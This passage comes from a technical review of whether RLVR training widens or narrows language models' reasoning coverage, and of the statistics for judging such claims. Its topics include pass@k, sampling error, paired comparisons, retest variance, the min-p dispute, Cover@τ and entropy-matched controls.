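Judging errors can distort the comparison in either direction. If a model has 20 traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one and the problem counts as solved. Such errors favour whichever model has more right answers with flawed reasoning, probably the base model, so they would make the trained model's lead look too small.

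Wrongly rejected traces have the opposite effect. A model with only one valid trace for a problem gets no credit if the judge wrongly rejects it, while a model with 50 valid traces would hardly be affected. Base models depend more on such rare successes. The judge was also told to look for missing steps and incomplete justification, so it could reject a base model's short but sound solution, or the trace that Yue and colleagues set aside as ambiguous.

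Judging each trace three times helps less than it seems to. Wen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts a trace with probability f, it will do so all three times with probability f³. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text three times. The researchers also checked difficult cases by hand and found that at least one of the three rules for combining the judgments always classified them correctly. This is guaranteed whenever the judgments disagree, because the most lenient rule then accepts the trace and the strictest rejects it. Checking selected cases also can't establish the error rate for the rest.

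The published examples convincingly show right answers with bad reasoning, so ordinary pass@k clearly counts some lucky answers as successes. It is less certain how much of the gap at K = 1,024 comes from better reasoning and how much from the judge's bias toward fuller explanations. Human experts could settle this by reading a random sample of accepted and rejected traces from both models, without knowing which model wrote them.

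### Newly solved problems and sampling noise

By 2026, researchers were comparing results on individual problems as well as totals. A model's total can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and tracked its results on 976 others from three tests. For 265 of those 976 problems, the base model had failed all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once.

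Many of these gains could be noise. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of getting no right answers in 256 attempts. In another 256 attempts, it has a 72% chance of getting at least one, so the problem could look newly solved even though the success rate had not changed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested for this by combining the 256 attempts before training with the 256 after it. If the success rate has not changed, the right answers are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 512. If there are c right answers, the chance that they all come after training is C(256, c)/C(512, c), which is 50% for one right answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one right answer and three had five or more.

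Even those three could be due to chance. If 100 problems had unchanged success rates and five right answers each among the 512 attempts, all five would fall after training for about three of the problems by chance alone. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also point out that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two consecutive checkpoints. This is also weak evidence, since a problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% would often be solved twice in a row.

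The losses are much clearer than the gains. After 20 passes through the data, the model solved 38 problems that the base model had missed, and missed 152 that the base model had solved. If nothing had changed, gains and losses would have been about equally common. Counting only problems where the model that solved them gave at least five right answers, there were three gains and 32 losses.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. A problem that the model solves in one of eight training attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it can't raise that score but can make the model's solutions less varied. On two harder tests, mean accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth training passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

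Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the base model on both tests. This gain may come from more varied answers rather than better reasoning, because every attempt on such problems is wrong and training can only push the model away from the answers it has just given.

Their full method gives the most weight to problems with no successes and some weight to those with one to three. It raised both scores, or at least did not lower pass@256.

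| Test | Base model, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

Mean accuracy can therefore rise without coverage falling. But there is little evidence in the table that coverage grew, because the only large gain is three problems on a 30-problem exam, in a single training run.

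The scores also depend on where the grader looks for an answer. In the analysis of individual problems, the base model solved about 71% of OlympiadBench within 256 attempts. Its score is 78.5% in the table, where a right answer in any box counts. The base model therefore probably answered some of the "missed" problems correctly, but put the answer in an unexpected place. However, the lenient rule gives the model several guesses when a response has several boxed answers.

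### Training with a few worked solutions

GRPO scores each attempt at a problem by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time. Under ordinary RLVR, a model therefore learns little from the problems that would most extend its abilities.

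Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the problems that the model could barely solve or could not solve. They then trained the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, followed by reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems.

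The new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across five models and three tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had missed 538 problems, and the new training solved 226 of these. The total missed fell to 350, so the newly trained models missed 38 problems that the base models had solved. Sampling noise can't explain about six gains for every loss.

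One published table gives 86 missed problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's scores imply about 53. Excluding that model, gains still outnumber losses by 173 to 33.

The cause of the gains is less clear. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so even Yue and colleagues would expect them to add something new. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model trained on the worked solutions alone. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of teaching combined with reinforcement learning can widen coverage, but not that reinforcement learning can do so by itself.

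Some gains may also come from more readable or complete answers. One base model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems with one attempt and 78.2% with 256, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge AIME solutions. Scores that low suggest that many answers were cut off or in the wrong form.

### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

The order of training stages may also affect the result. Developers normally train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on worked solutions, and finally use reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different points during training.

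When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. For a model trained on only 4 billion tokens of text, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning stage, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the drop in pass@32.

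That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, which also skipped fine-tuning but still found narrowing. One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while base models in the earlier study sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up. Another is that a very weak model has more room to improve. If its success rate on a problem is 2%, its pass@32 is only 48%, so raising the success rate also raises pass@32.

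The gains are also somewhat fragile. Some early runs did not improve at all, and the reported figures exclude them. Direct reinforcement learning did less well on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the earlier training.

### Sharper answers and wider coverage together

In another study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of RLVR. On GSM8K, mean accuracy (pass@1) rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and coverage (pass@256) from 94.5% to 96.9%, although the title reflects the sceptics' view.

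The rise in pass@256 is too small to be strong evidence. The test had 128 problems, so the 2.4-point gain is three problems, and a few rare successes could produce it by chance. The first measurement also came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study can't show whether the final model can solve more problems within 256 samples than the model could before RLVR.

The claim that training did not change the model's thinking is based on a different experiment. Bangera and Gupta inserted arithmetic mistakes into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. For one type of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 stages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences were within the margin of error, and results for two other types of mistake were similarly stable. By contrast, a classifier scored 0.93 at telling early stages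 from late ones at the final answer, but could barely distinguish them during the reasoning steps.

This suggests that RLVR did not change how this small model represents arithmetic mistakes. Better reasoning could also come from choosing a better method or planning further ahead, which the classifiers did not measure.

### Where the two sides stand

Some argue that RLVR concentrates existing ability. They say it makes a model much better at producing solutions it could already find, and that ordinary training reduces the range of problems it can solve with many attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that larger-scale training or better exploration might change this. The evidence that this range narrows after long training is strong, because the narrowing appears in programming as well as mathematics and the losses on individual problems are too large to be noise.

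Researchers who say that RLVR adds ability now make different claims. Wen and colleagues hold that it adds valid reasoning on hard problems and that pass@k hides this by counting lucky answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that coverage falls overall, but argue that some new problems become solvable and that choosing training problems better can prevent the losses. Cai and colleagues say coverage grows if the model first gets a little help with problems it can't solve, and Bansal and colleagues say it grows if reinforcement learning comes early enough. The strongest evidence of wider coverage comes from training that includes a teacher's solutions, while the evidence for reinforcement learning alone depends on a model's judgment of the traces, small numbers of problems or a low k.

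Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. One side could call this concentration, because the base model could already do each step, while the other could call it a new ability, because the base model would almost never complete the whole solution.

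The gain in single answers is real on either view. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, mean accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, so someone who asks once is far more likely to get a right answer. The base model's lead at large k matters to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably check them. Even then, the lead may partly reflect more varied guesses, so some researchers prefer scores such as Cover@τ, which count a problem only if the model solves it in at least a set share of attempts.

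## How much of a gain is measurement error

Several of the gains described so far amount to two or three problems on a 30-problem exam. We need to know whether such a gain would appear again in a second test before asking whether it reflects better reasoning or more varied answers.

Measurement error is the gap between a model's measured score and its true mean accuracy, and it is different from randomness in the policy. In the earlier example of a question answered correctly 30% of the time, drawing more answers reduced the error but left the policy unchanged. A model that always gives the same answers would get the same score every time, but its score on 30 questions could still be a poor guide to its accuracy on other questions.

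### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose a test has n questions and the tester draws K answers to each. If p is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, the variance of the average score is

(1/n) · [variance of p across questions + (mean of p(1 − p)) / K]

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive this formula in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and credit it to Miller (2024). If a model's success rate on a question is p, a single answer scored right or wrong has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K answers divides that variance by K. Success rates also differ between questions, so another set of n questions would have a different average even if the tester knew every p exactly. The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a larger population.

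Suppose a model solves half of the 30 AIME problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance of p is then 0.16, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.09. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

| Answers per question | Error from sampling answers | Error from the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
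| 1,000 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

More answers per question reduce only the sampling error. Halving the 7.3 points would take 120 questions.

Which error matters depends on the claim. The sampling error is enough for a claim only that a model does better on these 30 problems. A claim about competition mathematics in general needs the combined error, and even that understates the uncertainty if the exam is not typical. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

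The choice of questions matters most for models that answer consistently. In the brainteaser test described earlier, Tang found that Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right 80.3% of the time and got 74.0% of the 100 questions right in every run. The mean of p(1 − p) is at most the difference between those figures, 0.063. When K is 1, the two parts of the variance add up to 0.803 × 0.197, or 0.158, so the variance of p is at least 0.095. However often Tang repeated the test, the standard error for similar questions would stay above 3 points, about the size of the gain from extended thinking.

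### Comparing two methods on the same questions

A comparison can have a much smaller error than this if both methods answer the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so most of the error from the choice of questions cancels. In the formula, the variance of the gain across questions replaces the variance of p, and it is usually much smaller. The sampling errors of the two methods still add.

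In the AIME example, suppose a new method raises the success rate on the harder half from 10% to 20% and changes nothing else. The true overall gain is 5 points. The standard error of the measured gain is as follows.

| Answers per question | Each method gets its own 30 questions | Both methods get the same 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 9.8 | 1.4 |

The gain is more than three times its standard error when both methods are tested on the same questions with 64 answers per question. Neither the shared questions nor the 64 answers would be enough alone. Mirzaei paired all the comparisons between refinement and voting and got standard errors of 1.3 to 3.2 points with 150 questions. He estimates that they would be about 1.4 times as large without pairing.

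### Published gains that shrink in a second test

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. On AIME 2024, a 30-question exam, scores varied by up to 15 points. The paper gives the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, but sampling error on 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's main results, the standard deviation between runs on this exam is mostly 3 to 8 points.

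The researchers then retested published models under the same conditions, running each AIME exam ten times and MATH-500 three times. Each model below is the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ghosal and colleagues used, trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, no further training | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
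| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, including AIME. In the new test, the gains on AIME 2024 were between 0.2 and 2.6 points, and none was statistically significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

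That verdict is a little too harsh. The paper argues that the improvements fall within the range of the original model's individual runs, but an average over ten runs has only about a third of the error of a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. However, the model gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so its improvement may be real for the 2024 problems but weak evidence of improvement on others.

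Larger gains remained in the retest. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three models trained from it with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% to 79.4%. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models also kept their gains on both AIME exams. The retest therefore gives reason to doubt small improvements to models that already reason well, but not training in general.

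Software and settings can also change scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 15 points across temperatures from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 points across computing clusters running the same model. Some of this variation is due to chance. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest of 11 ten-run averages on AIME would typically exceed the lowest by about 5 points. Earlier experiments found that temperature usually has little effect on true mean accuracy, except when a model gets stuck in loops.

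Instruction-tuned models also scored lower when the researchers left out the chat template, the standard formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Taking more samples doesn't remove this error. If one method uses the right template and the other doesn't, more samples only give a more precise estimate of an unfair difference.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, with settings tuned separately for each model. The problem extends beyond small mathematics models. According to Milletarì and Kundu, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) found that small reported improvements on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, can be about as large as the evaluation noise.

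### Reporting the best of several runs

Running a test several times makes a score more reliable only if the researcher reports the average. If a model's true accuracy is 30% and single runs vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected score of the best of several runs is above 30% and rises with the number of runs.

| Runs to choose from | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
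|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 30.0% | 32.8% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 39.3% |

The same thing happens when a researcher tries several settings that are equally good. Someone who tests ten settings of a new method and one setting of an old method will on average report a gain of 7.7 points even if the two methods are identical. If the old method gets five settings, the false gain falls to 1.9 points, and with ten it disappears.

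A user could not obtain the best run's score in practice, as they could a pass@k score with a good verifier, because identifying the best run requires the answer key for the whole test. Settings can also differ in true accuracy, so the best score may reflect both a real advantage and luck. A fresh set of runs with the winning setting, preferably on new questions, helps separate the advantage from the luck.

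### The dispute over min-p

A dispute about a sampling rule called min-p shows how much tuning can matter. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed the rule to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Before each draw, min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 80% and the fraction is 0.1, the cutoff is 8%. The common alternative, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 90%.

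The paper concluded that min-p performs better across tests and temperatures. These are its scores for the model Mistral 7B.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

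Min-p has a large advantage at a fixed high temperature, but both rules do best at temperature 0.7, where they are practically tied. Guessing among GPQA's four options scores 25%, so min-p's 24-point lead at temperature 3 is probably the difference between a readable guess and no readable answer.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested whether min-p keeps its advantage when each rule is tuned equally. They ran GSM8K on 18 models, made up of nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. For min-p, top-p and a third rule, top-k, they tried six values of the rule's own parameter at each temperature, with three seeds. They then randomly drew the same number of configurations for each rule, up to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a blog post with the same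 title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better on the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

A second analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues is less fair to min-p. It subtracts the best score of any rival rule from min-p's best score, and the rival rules together have about three times as many chances to score high by luck. The first analysis avoids this problem and still finds no general advantage for min-p.

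The critics also found unequal tuning in a creative-writing test that used a language model as the judge. Min-p had about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as sampling with temperature alone. *Turning Up the Heat* had reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). Taking the higher score for both reduces min-p's lead from 1.94 points to 1.58, and taking the lower for both reduces it to 0.07. Its revised version gives the higher figure for top-p.

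In that revision, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing the rules at fixed temperatures by arguing that users often choose a temperature first. They compare 20 settings of each rule on GSM8K and report that min-p offers a better trade-off between voting accuracy and the variety of correct answers. They acknowledge that the two rules perform about equally at low temperatures.

On GSM8K, min-p's advantage in peak accuracy disappears for most models when the samplers are tuned equally. Its advantage at high temperatures remains, but accuracy there is lower than at ordinary temperatures. Using min-p at high temperatures could still be worthwhile for someone who wants varied answers and has a verifier. Comparing pass@k could test this. Schaeffer and colleagues say their conclusions rest on the original paper's evidence and their extensions of it, and that new evidence could change those conclusions.

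### Intervals for repeated runs

Milletarì and Kundu published a framework in November 2026 that organises results into attempts, tasks and scenarios such as retail or banking. Researchers average the attempts at each task, then average the tasks, and carry the error through each step. A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

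They applied the framework to a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. Mean accuracy rose in all five scenarios, including from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking and from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail. They report standard errors of 1.2 points for the banking gain and 0.8 for the retail gain. Twenty attempts per task would give those figures if the tasks were fixed, so they probably leave out how much the gain varies from task to task. Treating the before and after scores as independent, which ignores the benefit of pairing them by task, gives standard errors of 4.5 and 5.9 points. The banking gain is convincing with either standard error, but the retail gain might not carry over to new tasks.

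The 95% intervals for the overall change in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero, so the test detected no change in coverage. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but coverage may have changed by an amount too small for the test to detect.

Milletarì and Kundu also derive exact variances for the estimators of pass@k and of the chance that all k attempts succeed. Researchers have to put the observed success rate into these formulas, and this substitution fails at the extremes. If all 20 attempts at a task fail, the estimated error is zero, even though the true success rate may be above zero.

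Bayesian estimates avoid this problem by starting with a range of plausible success rates and updating it with the results. Milletarì and Kundu describe a method by Hariri and colleagues (2026) that ranks models this way and gives an interval for each underlying success rate. For example, if every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at first, after 20 failures in 20 attempts the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 13%. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could solve a problem in hundreds of attempts.

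The starting assumption matters when there are few attempts. After 20 failures on a question, the same calculation gives an average success rate of 4.5%. A model that failed all 20 attempts at every question on a very hard exam would get an estimated score of 4.5%, which is probably too high. Researchers can reduce this effect by drawing more answers or by choosing a starting assumption that reflects how hard the questions are.

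## Test designs that separate the explanations

A mean score doesn't show how often a model succeeds on each question. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of attempts. For example, Cover@0.8 is the share it answers correctly in at least 80% of attempts.

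### Cover@τ

Pass@k and mean accuracy can both be calculated from Cover@τ. On a question with success rate p, pass@k is zero when p is zero and has a slope of k(1 − p)^(k−1), so it equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from τ = 0 to τ = p. Each threshold that the question meets therefore adds k(1 − τ)^(k−1) to the total. When we average over questions, each threshold counts in proportion to the share of questions that meet it, which is Cover@τ:

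pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weights total 1, so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. At k = 1 all thresholds are weighted equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve, which equals mean accuracy. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% receive 92% of the weight.

Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same mean accuracy.

| | Right half the time on every question | Always right on half the questions, never on the rest |
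|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| At least one of ten attempts right | 99.9% | 50% |
| All ten attempts right | 0.1% | 50% |

The first model has the higher pass@k for every k above 1, although nobody could rely on it for any question.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods on OMEGA, a set of computer-generated math problems. They tested the trained models on problems that differed systematically from the training problems and averaged the results over five tasks.

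| Model | Mean accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

GRPO and GSPO have almost the same mean accuracy, but GRPO solves more questions occasionally and GSPO solves more of them reliably. KL-Cov, a method designed to keep entropy from collapsing during training, did best on every score. Its Cover@0.8 is 8.4 points higher than the original model's Cover@0.2, so at least 8.4% of the questions must have gone from a success rate below 20% to 80% or more.

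Thresholds above 50% are especially useful for testing whether a gain comes from more spread-out answers. Flattening the distribution over final answers lowers the top answer's share and can't lift any other answer above 50%. Flattening therefore can't raise Cover@τ when τ is above 0.5, so it can't explain the gains at 0.8 in the table. Some of those gains could come from the opposite change, concentrating probability on answers that were already the most common.

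Very low thresholds can reward guessing. One OMEGA task has only 30 possible answers in its test set, so a uniform guesser would answer each question correctly 3.3% of the time and score 100% on Cover@0.03. On that task, the original model solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts.

### Requiring several successes

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a question succeed, or p^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If c of n saved answers are right, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which Milletarì and Kundu credit to τ-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents. The simpler estimate (c/n)^k is too high on average. With p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, it averages 0.375, while the true value is 0.25. Pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights kτ^(k−1) that increase with the threshold τ.

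G-Pass@k covers the cases in between. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, define it as the chance that at least a fraction τ of k answers are right. If m is τk rounded up to a whole number, the estimate for one question is

Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs over every possible number of right answers j from m upwards. A τ just above zero gives pass@k, and τ = 1 gives pass^k.

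On a set of recent mathematics problems, with 48 answers per question, DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.1% at temperature 0 and 69.5% when all 16 of 16 answers had to be right. QwQ-32B-Preview fell further, from 72.7% to 40.1%. A model with a 95% success rate on a question gets all 16 answers right only 44% of the time, so G-Pass@k depends on k as well as τ. Cover@τ depends only on the success rates.

### Checking a claimed gain

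These scores don't include which wrong answers a model gives, so they can't show whether its top answer has changed. The seven steps below also use that information. Researchers have used most of them separately. The proposals here are to apply them together, to test extended reasoning by its top answers, and to build one of the controls by flattening saved answers.

A test can draw perhaps 100 answers per question from the original model and 100 with the new method, recording each final answer, whether the model finished, and how many tokens it used. With smaller samples, chance can more easily put a question on the wrong side of a Cover@τ threshold. For example, with ten attempts, a question with a true success rate of 70% will appear to reach 80% more than a third of the time.

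Comparing saved answers can show changes that scores don't. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer, before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model almost never solved, where the trained model often converged on wrong answers.

**2. Separate readability from content.** Compare the share of answers that are readable, then compare accuracy among the readable ones. Chen, Qu and Wang's three-part split does this for revised answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, uses a similar split for answers that run out of tokens. If f is the share of answers that finish and a is the accuracy of finished answers, mean accuracy is fa, and the change from old to new is

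(f_new − f_old) · a_new + f_old · (a_new − a_old)

The first term is the gain from finishing, and the second is the gain from being right more often. Yang applied the split to 20 models trained with reinforcement learning and to the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes in score.

Newly finished problems tend to be harder, which can hide an improvement. For four models whose starting versions often ran out of tokens at the training limit, the second term averaged only 0.2 points on physics problems. When Yang compared accuracy only on problems that both versions finished, the gain was 2.1 points.

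**3. Comparing top answers.** This test compares the most common readable answer to each question before and after, counting how many went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Flattening the distribution of final answers causes neither kind of change. Near-ties will flip by chance, and splitting the original model's answers into two random halves and counting the flips between them gives an estimate of how often. The before-and-after comparison should show clearly more flips, using samples of the same size.

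*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) contains the closest published analysis. It examines a model's probabilities for each possible move to determine whether reinforcement learning strengthens moves the model already preferred, makes unlikely correct moves more likely, or reinforces wrong ones.

More wrong-to-right changes are strong evidence against flattening of the final answers. But extra randomness in the reasoning trace can also change the top answer, so the next step is still necessary.

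**4. Researchers can match the entropy** by raising the original model's temperature until its answers are as varied as the new method's. They can then compare mean accuracy. If the two are equally accurate, added spread is enough to explain the gain. If the new method has lower entropy, they can lower the temperature instead.

**5. Resampling with an equal token budget.** Researchers sample independent answers from the original model, using as many tokens as the new method uses, and apply the same selection rule to both sets. Mirzaei and Verma used controls of this kind. Single-answer accuracy is still worth reporting because voting can raise accuracy through selection alone.

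**6. Subtracting a guessing baseline.** The model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning gives an estimate of the guessing rate g. If the model either solves a question or guesses, (p − g)/(1 − g) estimates how often it solves the question. The filter that Yue and colleagues applied to AIME is a simpler version of this step. A correct answer without reasoning can also come from knowledge, in which case the formula subtracts too much.

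**7. Paired intervals.** This test subtracts the old success rate from the new one on each question, then draws many random sets of questions, with replacement, and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of average gains. *BCT* (2026) uses paired intervals to test whether a low-temperature gain comes only from reduced variety. Its method had a higher pass@k than the standard one at k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and every interval for the difference was above zero.

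An average can hide opposite changes on individual tasks. Across the five business scenarios that Milletarì and Kundu tested, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on 291 of 507 tasks, lowered it on 126 and left 90 unchanged. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks. If nothing had changed, about 25 would have done so by chance.

### Making the entropy-matched control fair

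The control should match the entropy of final answers across independent attempts, because the test concerns how much those answers vary. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates answer entropy separately from the average entropy per token, using 32 answers per question. Both conditions need the same number of answers, since a small sample underestimates entropy.

Researchers should also choose the temperature by the entropy it produces, not by accuracy. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) does this when comparing a new fine-tuning method with two older ones. It rescales the older models' token probabilities until their average entropy matches the new model's. Picking the most accurate of several temperatures would give the control extra chances to score well by luck.

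Yue and colleagues matched entropy in their pass@k comparison by raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 on the AMC23 problems, which increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47.

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) addresses this question more closely. The kind of diffusion language model it uses starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens in any order. The method generates ten answers together and lowers the probability of a token in one answer if others already have it at the same position. Helcig and Jaggi measured spread as the chance that two answers to a question disagree, and estimated the accuracy of ordinary sampling at a temperature that produces the same amount of disagreement.

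| What varies the answers, on GSM8K | Disagreement | Accuracy of a single answer | Ordinary sampling at the same disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other answers' choices, first version | 46.6% | 56.2% | 48.8% |
| Other answers' choices, second version | 40.9% | 63.1% | 50.3% |
| The answer's own predictions, weak setting | 24.5% | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| The answer's own predictions, stronger setting | 32.6% | 53.6% | 52.4% |

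The first version beat ordinary sampling at the usual temperature of 0.6 by only 2.8 points, but it led by 7.4 points when the two methods had matching levels of disagreement. Much of its advantage came from adding variety without the usual loss of accuracy. The last two rows show that penalising an answer's own predictions did little more than raising the temperature would have done. The first version's lead shrank to 0.5 points when the model wrote in blocks of 32 tokens, a setting in which ordinary sampling was much more accurate.

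Two sets of outputs can have the same entropy but differ in quality and variety. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), temperature scaling gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same entropy, but the fine-tuned model scored 0.684 on a measure of varied vocabulary and the original scored 0.397. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) matched the entropy of training data with a temperature of about 1.9, but the outputs were less precise than the data. Moving the model to the closest distribution with enough entropy gave much better precision. Using a high temperature as the control can therefore make a new method look better than it should, because high temperature adds errors as well as spread.

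A second control avoids this problem. For each question, it calculates the share of the original model's saved outputs that gave each final answer, then flattens those shares, choosing β so that their entropy matches the new method's on that question. This gives the accuracy that flattening alone would have produced, without new sampling. Flattening can't add answers missing from the sample, so this control may slightly underestimate the effect of spread on accuracy.

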